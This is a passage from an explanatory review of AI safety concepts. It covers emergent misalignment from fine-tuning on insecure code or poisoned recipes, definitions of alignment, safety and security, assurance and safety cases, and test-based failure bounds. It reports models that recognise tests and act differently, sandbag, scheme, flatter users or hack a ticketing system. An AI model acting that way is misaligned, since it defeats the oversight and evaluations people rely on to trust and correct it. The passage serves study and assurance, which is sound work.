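| GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |

In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, but never to someone bored on a road trip. Training on good examples after the insecure code worked better than mixing the two. After 10,000 good examples, the rate of misaligned answers with the coding template was 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without it.

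A developer who treated this as an alignment problem, retrained the model and repeated the standard questions would wrongly conclude that the problem had gone. A robustness test could find it, but only if it varied the conditions in the right way. Robustness testers usually look for trouble in inputs unlike the training data, but Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that emergent misalignment was worse on prompts closer to the flawed data. Across twelve combinations of model and flawed dataset, the correlation between distance from the flawed data and misbehaviour averaged −0.73. They measured distance inside the model before the flawed training, so a developer who knows which data was bad can predict where to look.

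Researchers disagree about what the model has learned. Wang and colleagues found an internal feature in GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. This suggests a change of character, which fits definitions of alignment based on goals. Li and colleagues see the behaviour as ordinary generalisation from the data. In one test, they identified a direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. Removing that direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made the second model worse. This is evidence against a single cause across all models, but they did not test GPT-4o, so Wang and colleagues' finding may still hold there.

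### Verdicts under the main definitions

The table assumes that the chatbot's training penalised harmful answers and that the developer of the third model included insecure code by mistake. "Yes" means the case is a failure under that definition.

| Definition | Persuaded chatbot | CoinRun agent | Model trained on insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification: the reward differs from what designers want (Leike and colleagues) | No | No | Yes |
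| Robustness as level of performance (ISO/IEC) | Only if refusing counts as the correct answer | Yes, its score fell | Not if it still does its tasks well |
| Robustness as safe behaviour (Bengio and colleagues) | Yes | No, missing a coin harms nobody | Yes |
| Robustness as intended behaviour (Singapore) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alignment as trying to do what the operator wants (Christiano) | Not if the user is the operator | Yes | Probably, if the answers reflect what it is trying to do |
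| Alignment as intended behaviour (Singapore) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alignment as the goal pursued (Dragan and colleagues) | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |

The two Singapore definitions count all three cases as failures, so they don't help a developer choose a remedy. Leike and colleagues' test is more useful. It points to the training data in the third case, where removing the insecure code would be the obvious first step. But the test explains only part of that failure, because nothing in the training rewarded praise for Nazis.

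The CoinRun agent is the clearest case where the definitions conflict. It had the right reward but failed when conditions changed, so Leike and colleagues' test makes it a robustness problem. Dragan and colleagues would call it misaligned because it pursued the wrong goal. Both descriptions are accurate. More varied training, the remedy that worked, is a standard way to improve robustness.

### Whether the border is only bookkeeping

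One could conclude that the border between robustness and alignment is a matter of labeling. Langosco and colleagues first called their finding an "objective robustness failure" and later switched to "goal misgeneralization", partly to avoid confusion with badly specified rewards. Both terms describe the same behavior, in which the agent ran past the coin. Some techniques also apply to both robustness and alignment. Training against the highest regret uses the worst-case measure for shifted distributions from the section on robustness, with regret as the loss. Shah and colleagues list "robust training", which includes training on adversarial inputs, among their remedies for misalignment.

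The label matters because it determines which team receives a problem, which tests that team runs and whose budget pays for the work. Shah and colleagues group risks by the remedies they need, and the tests differ between groups. To test defences against misuse, a team plays a malicious user and tries to get something harmful out of the model. To test defences against misalignment, the team makes the model itself attempt harm and checks whether monitoring and other safeguards stop it. A company that classified every harmful answer as misuse might never run the misalignment test.

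Suppose the hospital fine-tunes its assistant on a batch of careless medical answers, and it starts to encourage patients to commit fraud. If the hospital calls this misuse, its security staff may look for malicious users and block their accounts, which won't help because ordinary patients are getting these answers too. If the hospital calls it a training problem, somebody will check the batch. Shah and colleagues explain why they group risks as they do but do not measure the effects of a wrong label. How often such mistakes happen is also an open question.

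One technique can serve several labels, as the bookkeeping view holds, but the labels can also call for opposite remedies. Making an agent more capable helps if it gets stuck, but may make it more dangerous if it has the wrong goal. Before assigning the problem to a team, the hospital could record whether the training rewarded the right behaviour, whether the assistant was still competent when it failed, and which conditions set off the failure. In the fraud case, those answers would make the problem a job for both the people who manage the training data and the testers, who would need to try questions that resemble the bad batch.

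## Why an aligned system may still be unsafe, and how safety differs from security

An aligned system does, or tries to do, what somebody wants. A safe system is unlikely to hurt anyone. AI developers often treat the first property as if it guaranteed the second, argues the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. She wrote the paper in March 2023 for the security firm Trail of Bits, and it appeared on a public preprint server in June 2026. Her argument runs as follows:

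1. Value alignment means designing a system so that its goals and behaviour match human values.
2. What people want from a system depends on their values, and engineers already call a statement of it a **system requirement**. Alignment is therefore one type of system requirement.
3. Safety means preventing a system from harming people, the natural environment or property. Safety engineers look for harm that a system can do even when it meets its requirements, and then add functions that make the harm rarer or less serious.
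4. Meeting a requirement therefore does not make a system safe, so alignment is not safety. Khlaaf adds that it is not "a subset of safety" either.

Her example is an automated car. One system requirement is that the car gets into the correct lane before a turn. A matching safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

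Suppose the car is doing 10 metres per second and pulls in front of a driver doing 20. To avoid a collision, she has to lose the difference in speed, Δv, within the gap between them, d. If she reacts at once, she has to brake at

Δv² ÷ 2d

With a gap of 25 metres, this is 100 ÷ 50 = 2, which is just acceptable. With a gap of 15 metres, it is 100 ÷ 30, or about 3.3, so the car has met its system requirement but broken its safety requirement. If it waits for a larger gap and misses the turn, it has met its safety requirement but broken its system requirement.

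### Two replies to Khlaaf

Some definitions of alignment, including those of Bengio and colleagues and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, cover society as well as the user. Under these definitions, a car that endangers other drivers to make a turn is not aligned.

Khlaaf anticipates part of this reply. She argues that even if developers include preventing harm in their idea of alignment, a complex system built with good intentions will still have unexplored hazards. The car example supports her. Most people value other drivers' lives, but an engineer cannot work out from that value whether 15 metres is enough. Engineers have to study how collisions happen to arrive at the limit of 2 metres per second squared. Once they have found such a limit, however, they can add it to the specification, and a car that meets the whole specification will stay within it. Khlaaf's argument therefore shows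 that developers need to search for harms they have not thought to forbid, but it is less convincing as proof that alignment and safety are entirely separate ideas.

The other reply is that many dangers come from systems that do not do what people intended, such as the AI that hacked a ticketing system to get cinema seats. Khlaaf accepts this when she writes that safety also covers "failures arising in an attempt to meet said intent". If so, making systems do what people intend will remove some hazards, and that work seems to be part of safety. Other alignment work, such as making a chatbot less talkative, has little to do with harm. Alignment and safety are probably best seen as overlapping, with neither contained in the other.

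Her main conclusion holds despite both replies. Suppose a man picks up his partner's phone and asks the hospital assistant what her tablets are for. It answers correctly from the leaflet and breaks none of its rules, but it reveals an illness that she has kept from him. The company that supplied the model could have tested its alignment thoroughly without discovering this risk, because the answer is accurate and polite.

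To find such harms, Khlaaf recommends a separate risk assessment for each use of a general-purpose model. Each assessment would start with an **operational design domain**, a description of the conditions in which the system is meant to work. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow, and aviation authorities approve a particular design of aircraft rather than vehicles in general. The hospital's description would include who can pick up the phone. She concedes that estimating how likely each harm is is still an open problem for AI, because engineers design a model's learning process but not what it learns.

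### What "AI safety" covers

The narrowest definitions limit AI safety to accidents. Amodei and colleagues did this in 2016, and *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defends a similar limit. The 2025 paper defines AI safety as the property of avoiding "unintended harmful outcomes" to individuals, environments or institutions, despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. This excludes intentional harm but includes unintended harm of any severity, from biased decisions to human extinction.

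In Bengio and colleagues' glossary, a safe system is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". Stanford HAI also lists misuse, along with accidents and loss of human control.

Bengio and colleagues define a malfunction as a failure to operate as the developer or user intended. A car that makes its turn as designed and forces another driver to brake hard has arguably not malfunctioned, and nobody has misused it. Read strictly, their wording leaves out this harm, which is the kind Khlaaf treats as central to safety. Lin and colleagues' definition includes it because the harm was unintended, even though the manoeuvre was intended.

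| Source | Accidents | Deliberate misuse | Harm from a system that works as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, if poor design is the cause |
| Lin and colleagues | Yes | Mostly under security | Yes, if nobody meant the harm |
| Bengio and colleagues, glossary | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Stanford HAI | Yes | Yes | Covered by the phrase "don't cause harm", but not among its examples |
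| Khlaaf | Yes | Yes, since a threat can be a type of hazard | Yes, the central case |

A document can also use "safety" more broadly than its own glossary does. The *International AI Safety Report* has a chapter on systemic risks, including effects on jobs, although AI can displace workers without malfunctioning or being used by criminals. The range of topics treated under "AI safety" can change even between editions of the same report. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2026 edition leaves out to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities.

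Lin and colleagues trace the term's breadth to its history. From the mid-2000s, people who worried about superintelligent machines used "safety" to mean protecting humanity from AI, whatever the cause of the harm, and some kept the word as they took on new risks such as cyberattacks. Lin and colleagues accept that a broad term can be useful in public debate, but argue that the breadth makes it harder to match a risk with the right technical defence.

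The definitions also differ on whether safety includes alignment and security. Stanford HAI counts both among the aims of AI safety. Lin and colleagues treat alignment as part of safety but security as separate, and Khlaaf treats alignment as separate too.

### Two ways to separate safety from security

For Khlaaf, safety is about preventing a system from harming the world around it, while security is about preventing the world from harming the system. Security engineers traditionally protect confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), integrity (they cannot alter it) and availability (the system keeps running).

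Lin and colleagues distinguish safety from security by intention. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message. Noise on the line may change it by accident, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. Bob recalculates the checksum when the message arrives, and a mismatch reveals the error. But if Eve makes the same change on purpose, she can also replace the checksum with one that matches. To detect her, Alice has to calculate the number with a secret key that only she and Bob know.

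The two tests agree on simple cases and disagree on others:

| Case | By direction of harm | By intention |
|---|---|---|
| An automated car forces another driver to brake hard | Safety | Safety |
| A thief copies a company's model | Security | Security |
| A flood destroys the hospital's servers, and patients get no answers | Security, then safety | Safety |
| A fraudster asks a chatbot for scam emails | Safety | Security |
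| A hacker takes over a car and crashes it | Security, then safety | Security |

Misuse is the hardest to classify as either safety or security. Bengio and colleagues put it under safety and limit security to resilience against "technical interference", such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code. Their definitions don't make clear whether a cleverly worded prompt that gets past a chatbot's safeguards is technical interference or only malicious use.

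Lin and colleagues divide misuse into safety and security cases. They class a patient's reliance on a chatbot's false medical advice as misuse in a safety context, because the fault lies in the system and nobody was hostile. If an attacker uses a hidden instruction to make the chatbot write malicious code, they class it as a security matter. This division works for their examples, but not for a fraudster who builds his own chatbot. The harm is intended, so it falls outside their definition of safety. Their definition of security covers attacks on a system's "data, algorithms, or operations", and nobody has attacked this one. They list deliberate misuse among security threats, but their formal definition doesn't support including it.

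The fraudster's chatbot is unsafe by Khlaaf's test because it harms other people. She applies the same reasoning to **red teaming**. In computer security, a red team stages an attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers use the term for probing a model for harmful outputs. Khlaaf considers this safety work and would rather call it boundary testing or stress testing.

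Privacy breaches are harder to classify, and Khlaaf acknowledges that safety and security overlap here. If the assistant reveals a patient's illness to their partner, it harms a person, which is a safety failure. It also discloses confidential data to somebody with no right to see it, which is a classic security failure, and the obvious remedy is a login. An incident report would lose less information if it recorded both who was harmed and whether anybody intended the harm, instead of choosing one label.

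Work on safety also affects security, and vice versa. A remote diagnostic link that helps a manufacturer find dangerous faults in a car also gives hackers a new way in. Conversely, Lin and colleagues note that training a model to resist attacks can make it less accurate for ordinary users.

### The renaming of the British and American institutes

Britain announced its AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, in November 2023. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". A new team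 would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, Kyle told Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee the same day, Kyle (2025) added that the change matched what the public expected of such a body. Other parts of his department would deal with bias, for example through a fairness programme and work on AI assurance.

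Critics saw a change of direction. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* described a significant departure from the original mandate, which had included social harms. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported fears of a move from safety towards national security, and quoted critics including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. Both sides can be partly right. Even if a team has always spent most of its time on weapons and cyberattacks, a public statement that it will not focus on bias narrows what people can expect from it.

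The British use of "security" fits neither technical definition well. Most of the harms on the government's list reach the public through an AI system, so a definition based on the direction of harm would class them as safety problems. A definition based on intention fits better, because these harms involve criminals or hostile states. But both of Kyle's documents also warn that risks may come "from the models themselves", which Lin and colleagues would call a safety problem. The harms on the list are linked by their severity and their connection to crime or national defence. The engineering distinction also does not explain why bias is excluded. Khlaaf's example of an AI hazard is a language model whose biased text harms some groups more than others, and she rates its possible severity as "Critical".

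On 3 June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from its name without adding "security". In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre would nevertheless test models for risks to national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look for hidden backdoors in rival countries' systems and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Its list of risks overlaps heavily with Britain's, although only Britain had recently put "security" in its institute's name. The word "demonstrable" may matter more than the difference in names, since it could exclude the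 future risks from models themselves that Kyle said Britain could not afford to ignore.

The American center's name has kept changing. In June 2026, a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). By November, it was instead called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the homeland security secretary correcting a reporter who asked about AI during a nationwide halt to flights.

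A centre's name is also a poor guide to how much work it does. ABC News reported that the American centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

Chinese engineers have long used one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security, so a translator who followed this habit would give the British institute the same name before and after its renaming. In May 2026, Xingyu Zhao of Wuhan University opened *此安全非彼安全* ("Not all *anquan* is the same") with this example and proposed that technical writers keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* (安保) for security.

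He argues that using *anquan* for both safety and security can hide missing evidence. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its automated car has a safeguard for every dangerous situation it has identified. A hacker could invalidate that claim by bypassing the check on software updates and changing how sensitively the car detects obstacles. Reviewers who see only an "*anquan* problem" might check whether the list of dangerous situations is complete without asking how the manufacturer protects its updates. The word also makes some research hard to name. "Security-informed safety", the study of how attacks can undermine safety, translates roughly as "*anquan*-informed *anquan*".

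Zhao translates "security" as *anbao* and keeps *anquan* for "safety", because standards already use *anquan* in the Chinese term for "functional safety", which means protection against dangerous faults in electronic systems. *Anbao* already refers to protecting people and institutions, as in the security arrangements between China's embassy in Peru and the Peruvian police. He rejects *anfang* (安防) because Chinese readers associate it with burglar alarms and surveillance cameras.

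His proposal would keep the official titles of laws and standards. A writer citing China's Cybersecurity Law, which has *anquan* in its name, would use that name and then explain that the article calls the subject *anbao*. New papers, textbooks and project documents would use the separate words from the start.

Zhao thinks the most serious objection is that existing usage is well established. He replies that an ambiguous word does more damage once it is built into forms, checklists and databases, and that his proposal gives people an alternative to try. Others may object that *anbao* doesn't sound like a computing term, but neither did "firewall" or "cloud" at first. Some say that safety and security are too closely connected to separate, but he answers that people need two words to describe how one affects the other.

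That last answer is convincing, and the proposal would take little effort to try. Its benefits are less certain, because Zhao supports them with examples and does not measure how often Chinese engineers actually misunderstand each other. Readers would also have to learn that *anquan* means security in the title of a law but not in the article about it. Zhao lists foreseeable misuse as a source of safety risk and misuse as a source of security risk, so an engineer who adopted his vocabulary would still have to decide whether a fraudster's chatbot is a problem of *anquan* or *anbao*.

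## Assurance and safety cases: what gives grounds for confidence

A hospital that has defined "safe" may still not know whether its AI assistant is safe. **Assurance** is the work that gives people grounds for confidence about this, but not a guarantee. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a guide from Britain's defence research laboratory, distinguishes assurance from "ensurance" (not really a word, Dstl admits), which would promise that nothing will go wrong, and from insurance, which offers protection, often money, if something does. The guide also warns that assessors who find no negative evidence at all "probably haven't looked hard enough".

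### Five definitions of assurance

In 2018, DeepMind researchers made assurance one of their three categories of AI safety, using the word for monitoring, understanding and controlling a system. The ICLR workshop that adopted their categories also put privacy research under assurance, along with the problem of telling whether a system works as intended when it has no formal specification.

Rudner and Toner's 2021 definition for CSET is narrower. They define assurance as seeking to establish that a system "can be analyzed and understood easily by human operators". An off switch would not count, because an operator can stop a machine without understanding it.

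The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Glossary of Terms* (NTIA, 2024) defines assurance as the product of practices that can provide "justified confidence" that a system works in context "in a trustworthy fashion and as claimed". NTIA took the phrase "justified confidence" from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and traced it to international software standards, including ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026. MITRE's own definition requires confidence that a system works effectively "with acceptable levels of risk to its stakeholders". The difference matters when a supplier claims very little. If the hospital's supplier claims only that the assistant repeats the leaflets accurately, tests can show that it works as claimed, even though patients who take painkillers missing from the leaflets are still at risk. NTIA's word "trustworthy" may cover those patients, but MITRE's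 wording covers them more directly.

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes assurance as providing ways to "measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems". This definition also covers communication, so a company that tests its system but doesn't share the results has completed only part of assurance. The Singapore glossary of 2026 defines assurance as determining whether a system performs as intended, with a sound specification as a precondition.

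| Source | What assurance provides | What might count at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's researchers, 2018 | Monitoring, understanding and control | An alarm and an off switch |
| Rudner and Toner, 2021 | A system that its operators can understand | A display of the leaflet sentence behind each answer |
| NTIA, 2024 | Justified confidence that the system is trustworthy and works as claimed | Test results that support the supplier's claims |
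| UK government, 2025 | Measurement, evaluation and communication of trustworthiness | An outside firm's report that the hospital can publish |
| Singapore glossary, 2026 | A finding on whether the system performs as intended | A check against a specification that meets patients' needs |

A hospital could do any one of these jobs and neglect the others. It could install an off switch to limit the harm from dangerous answers without knowing how often they occur, or run good tests to measure how often they occur without preventing any of them. Like many definitions of alignment, the Singapore wording does not specify whose intentions count.

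The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* has no entry for "assurance", which is surprising because the British department that published the report also published the assurance roadmap. The glossary does define a **safety case** as a structured argument that a system is "acceptably safe in a given operational context", and an **audit** as a formal review of whether an organisation or system complies with relevant standards, policies or procedures.

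Sources disagree on whether an audit must be independent. In the *International AI Safety Report*, an organisation can carry out an audit internally, but NTIA reserves the word for independent evaluations. A company that says it has "audited" its model may therefore mean a check by its own staff. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023) reported that people who assess AI risks had no single standard process or common vocabulary, though they used many of the same components.

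### The British market for assurance

Assurance is also an industry in Britain. The government estimates that it contributed £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024 and employs about 12,500 people. Ministers think it could contribute more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall, which would require growth of about 30% a year for eleven years.

The size of the market depends on what counts as assurance. The roadmap lists more than 524 companies in the market but also gives an estimate of 161 "UK-based assurance firms", without explaining the difference. The smaller figure may exclude foreign companies, or those for which assurance is a sideline.

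Buyers have little information to help them choose an assessor. Some certificates in AI assurance exist, but no organisation accredited by UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, issues one. The roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum finding that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. Assessors also complain that the companies they examine withhold information, sometimes to protect trade secrets. An assessor who cannot see the training data, for example, may not know which test questions it includes.

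The government considered three ways to improve quality: certifying individual assessors, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting whole firms. It chose to start with individuals because best practice is still changing, and certifying processes could lock in methods that experts do not yet agree on. Certification can also be slow. Approval under one international cybersecurity scheme takes six months to a year on average.

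The planned consortium existed by June 2026. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) lists the consortium's tasks for its first year: a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills that assessors need, and a map of the information they need from clients. BCS, the professional body for computing, chairs the consortium, and techUK, a trade association, leads its industry group. Although techUK promotes the sector, it acknowledges that demand for assurance exists but "the profession to deliver it credibly does not yet".

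These plans do little to address a conflict of interest. A developer that pays for its own assessment can hire a different assessor if it dislikes the result, and a voluntary code gives assessors limited protection against that pressure. The plans also cover assessors but defer the certification of AI products. The hospital may one day be able to hire a certified assessor, but it will still have to judge whether the assessor's report gives good reasons to trust its assistant.

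### A safety case for the hospital assistant

Engineers in dangerous industries use a safety case to set out their reasons for confidence. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and it has since spread to aircraft, cars, health care and high-rise buildings. *AssuranceOps*, by DNV, which sells assurance services, compares the work to building a legal case. The work begins with a claim, such as "The ship can navigate safely in fog", and provides evidence, such as simulations and test results, along with an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

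The hospital's main claim could be that the assistant is acceptably safe for answering adult patients' questions about their prescribed medicines while a pharmacist is on duty. Suppose the hospital decides that "acceptably safe" means no more than one dangerous answer in 1,000, and breaks the main claim into four smaller ones:

| Claim | Evidence | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital knows how answers could hurt patients | A list of hazards from pharmacists and two years of incident reports | People who deal with medication errors every day know the common ones |
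| Dangerous answers are rare | 3,000 test questions with no dangerous answer | The questions are a random sample of those patients asked last year |
| Staff catch most dangerous answers | A filter that holds back any reply about changing a dose until a pharmacist has read it | Most of the serious hazards on the list involve a change of dose |
| The case will still hold next year | A contract under which the supplier announces every update, and a rule that the hospital then repeats the tests | The assistant changes only when the supplier updates it |

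A reviewer should examine the arguments most closely. The pharmacists' list probably omits cases like a man picking up his partner's phone and learning about her illness, because nobody would have recorded that as a medication error. The argument for the last claim fails because the hospital also revises its own leaflets, and a badly worded leaflet could make the assistant's answers dangerous without any update from the supplier.

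Without the arguments, the reviewer would have four claims and some documents, but no explanation of how the documents support the claims. Feakins and colleagues found this gap in a published template for the most capable AI systems. The template cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but gives no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

### What 3,000 clean tests can show

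The claim that dangerous answers are rare may look like the most secure part of the case, because it has numbers behind it. Let p be the assistant's true rate of dangerous answers. The chance that it gets through n independent tests without a dangerous answer is

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If p were 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 clean tests would be 0.999<sup>3000</sup>, or about 5%. If p were higher, the chance would be lower still. A clean result therefore lets the hospital say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.1%. For large n, the upper bound is roughly

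3 ÷ n

The assistant could still give about 1,000 dangerous answers in a million uses. The true number may be much lower, or even zero, but 3,000 tests are too few to show that.

| Tests with no failure | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures that this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

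The bottom row is out of reach for most organisations. At 10,000 questions a month, the hospital's patients would take 25 years to ask three million questions. A computer could generate that many much faster, but somebody would have to grade the answers, and a pharmacist who graded one every two minutes would need 100,000 hours. The hospital could use another AI system to grade them, but it would then need evidence that this system graded reliably.

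One dangerous answer in 3,000 tests raises the upper bound to about 0.16%, which exceeds the hospital's limit. If the engineers corrected that answer and ran the same 3,000 questions again, a clean result would be weak evidence of how the assistant handles new questions, because they would have changed it to pass this particular test.

The calculation depends on five assumptions, and each can fail:

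- **The tests resemble real use.** Suppose 2% of real questions come from parents asking about children's doses, and the testers leave these out. If the assistant answers 10% of them dangerously, the overall rate is at least 0.2%, twice the supposed upper bound.
- **The tests are independent.** If the hospital makes 3,000 questions by rewording 300 originals ten times each, it may learn little more than it would from 300 tests. The bound is then closer to 1%.
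- **The graders notice every dangerous answer.** If they miss half, the bound doubles to 0.2%.
- **The system stays the same.** An update, a new leaflet or a change in the instructions can make old results irrelevant.
- **The system behaves the same way in tests as in use.** A language model may not.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) concludes that very high confidence requires a thorough understanding of a system's internal design and operation, as well as testing. An engineer who knows how steel bends can predict how a bridge will carry loads that nobody has tested, but nobody understands a large language model well enough to make the same kind of prediction about questions it has never received. Rudner and Toner's definition of assurance is useful here because understanding could justify confidence that no practical number of tests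 can.

### When a model recognises the test

Apollo Research could not draw a reliable conclusion from its tests of Claude 4.6 because some language models can distinguish tests from real use.

The upper bound also needs the correction for recognised tests described in the section on alignment. If the assistant recognises 90% of the 3,000 tests and is always careful in those, the hospital has in effect run only 300, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 1%. Unless the hospital can rule this out, it cannot rely on the 0.1% figure. The Singapore contributors recommend reducing the problem by removing clues that reveal a test and watching for suspicious behaviour during testing.

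The hospital could instead have pharmacists check the first 3,000 answers before patients see them, which would take about nine days. This would give better evidence than a laboratory test because the questions would be real, with no artificial clues for the assistant to detect. The assistant might still detect that someone was checking its answers, and nine days in June would include few questions about flu medicines. The method suits common, limited harms but would work badly for a model that might help someone build a weapon, since such requests are rare and a single mistake could be disastrous.

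A simple filter can also help, because a filter that follows fixed rules cannot recognise a test. Suppose the hospital writes 300 dangerous replies and the filter stops all of them. The bound on the share it misses is 1%. Together with a bound of 0.1% on dangerous answers from the assistant, this gives

0.1% × 1% = 0.001%

or about 10 failures in a million uses. To reach that figure by testing the assistant alone, the hospital would need 300,000 clean tests, compared with 3,300 here. The combined result has a slightly weaker guarantee, since each bound has its own 5% chance of error, and it requires the 300 replies to resemble the assistant's real mistakes. If the assistant's worst mistakes don't mention doses, the filter won't stop them. The 0.1% figure also still depends on the assistant behaving normally in tests. Even so, the calculation shows why control belongs with assurance in DeepMind's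 definition. A safeguard that people can understand and test separately reduces how much they need to know about the model.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Since 2024, researchers have tried to adapt safety cases to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, proposed them as a basis for deciding whether a company may train and release such a model. They focus on catastrophes, which they define as harm on the scale of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, and sort the possible arguments into four kinds:

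- **Inability:** the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- **Control:** safeguards would stop the model if it tried.
- **Trustworthiness:** the model could cause a catastrophe, but it would not try.
- **Deference:** credible AI advisers judge that the model is safe. This is for systems too advanced for people to assess themselves.

A model's ability to recognise tests weakens these arguments to different degrees. It most weakens the argument from trustworthiness, which depends on the model behaving as well in use as it does in tests. Inability is easier to show, but a model might deliberately perform badly to hide what it can do (**sandbagging**), and the argument fails once a model is capable enough to cause the harm in question. The argument from control does not assume that the model has good intentions, because testers have it attack the safeguards, but the model could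 hold back there too. The argument from deference moves the problem to the advisers, who would need their own safety case.

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) suggest that a developer could write a safety case before deciding whether to release a system, have an outside auditor review the case, and share it with its board or a regulator. They want safety cases to complement the safety frameworks that many developers have published. A framework is a company-wide policy, while a safety case assesses one system and can explain how the developer applied the framework to it, including where that required judgement. They also acknowledge that there was "still little clarity" at the time about what such a case would look like.

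The idea spread quickly. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024. Much of the later work builds directly on the kinds of argument that Clymer and colleagues described. One template, for example, shows how a developer could argue that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks.

### Evidence from the whole life of a system

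Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, think this research uses the term "safety case" without enough of the method. Their main objection is that its safety cases rely mostly on tests done at release. In the industries that developed the method, engineers begin the safety case when they start designing a system and keep revising it until the system goes out of use.

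They compare this with aircraft engines, which people have grounds to trust because the designers made careful decisions at every stage. Tests, such as checking what happens when a bird hits the engine, are only one part of the evidence. A frontier developer that tests a finished model, finds no dangerous behaviour and declares it safe has left out the evidence that the model was designed carefully.

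For AI, the earlier part would include decisions such as these:

- whether to remove information about weapons from the training data;
- whether to build a model that reasons in a form people cannot read, if that makes it perform better;
- how the organisation handles warnings from its own staff.

Feakins and colleagues use this to challenge the usual justification for AI safety cases, which is that safety cases have worked in other dangerous industries. If AI developers do not adopt the techniques those industries use, success there is no reason to expect success with AI.

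The criticism fits some of its targets better than others. Clymer and colleagues say they focus on deployment decisions, but note that their framework could also apply to decisions about further training. Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss steps across a system's whole life, as Feakins and colleagues acknowledge. Benjamin Hilton and colleagues at the AI Security Institute also mention steps during development, but imply that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues argue the reverse, because when nobody fully understands a powerful model, people depend more on the care of the organisation that runs it.

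Their alternative follows the usual order of risk management. The developer lists the hazards, removes those it can, makes the others less likely or less severe, and records who accepts the remaining risk. For example, a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer cannot remove every relevant fact from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse such requests. Because that training is imperfect, it also teaches the model to reason about its safety rules before answering. A named person then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A regulator could see from this record what the developer did and why, which a table of test scores would not show.

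It would also reveal side effects. Training a model on people's ratings can make it refuse dangerous requests more often, but can also lead it to flatter users. In Feakins and colleagues' scheme, somebody has to explicitly accept the risk of flattery.

Their method leaves two difficulties unsolved, one being that decisions during development are weaker evidence for AI than for aircraft. An engineer can calculate how a thicker wing will carry a load, but an AI developer usually has to test a model to find out how a change in the training data alters its behaviour, and the model may recognise the test. Feakins and colleagues cite a result from OpenAI and Apollo Research, who used a new training method to reduce scheming (a model secretly pursuing aims of its own) from over 10% to under 1%. They treat this as evidence that a decision during development reduced risk, but the percentages come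 from tests.

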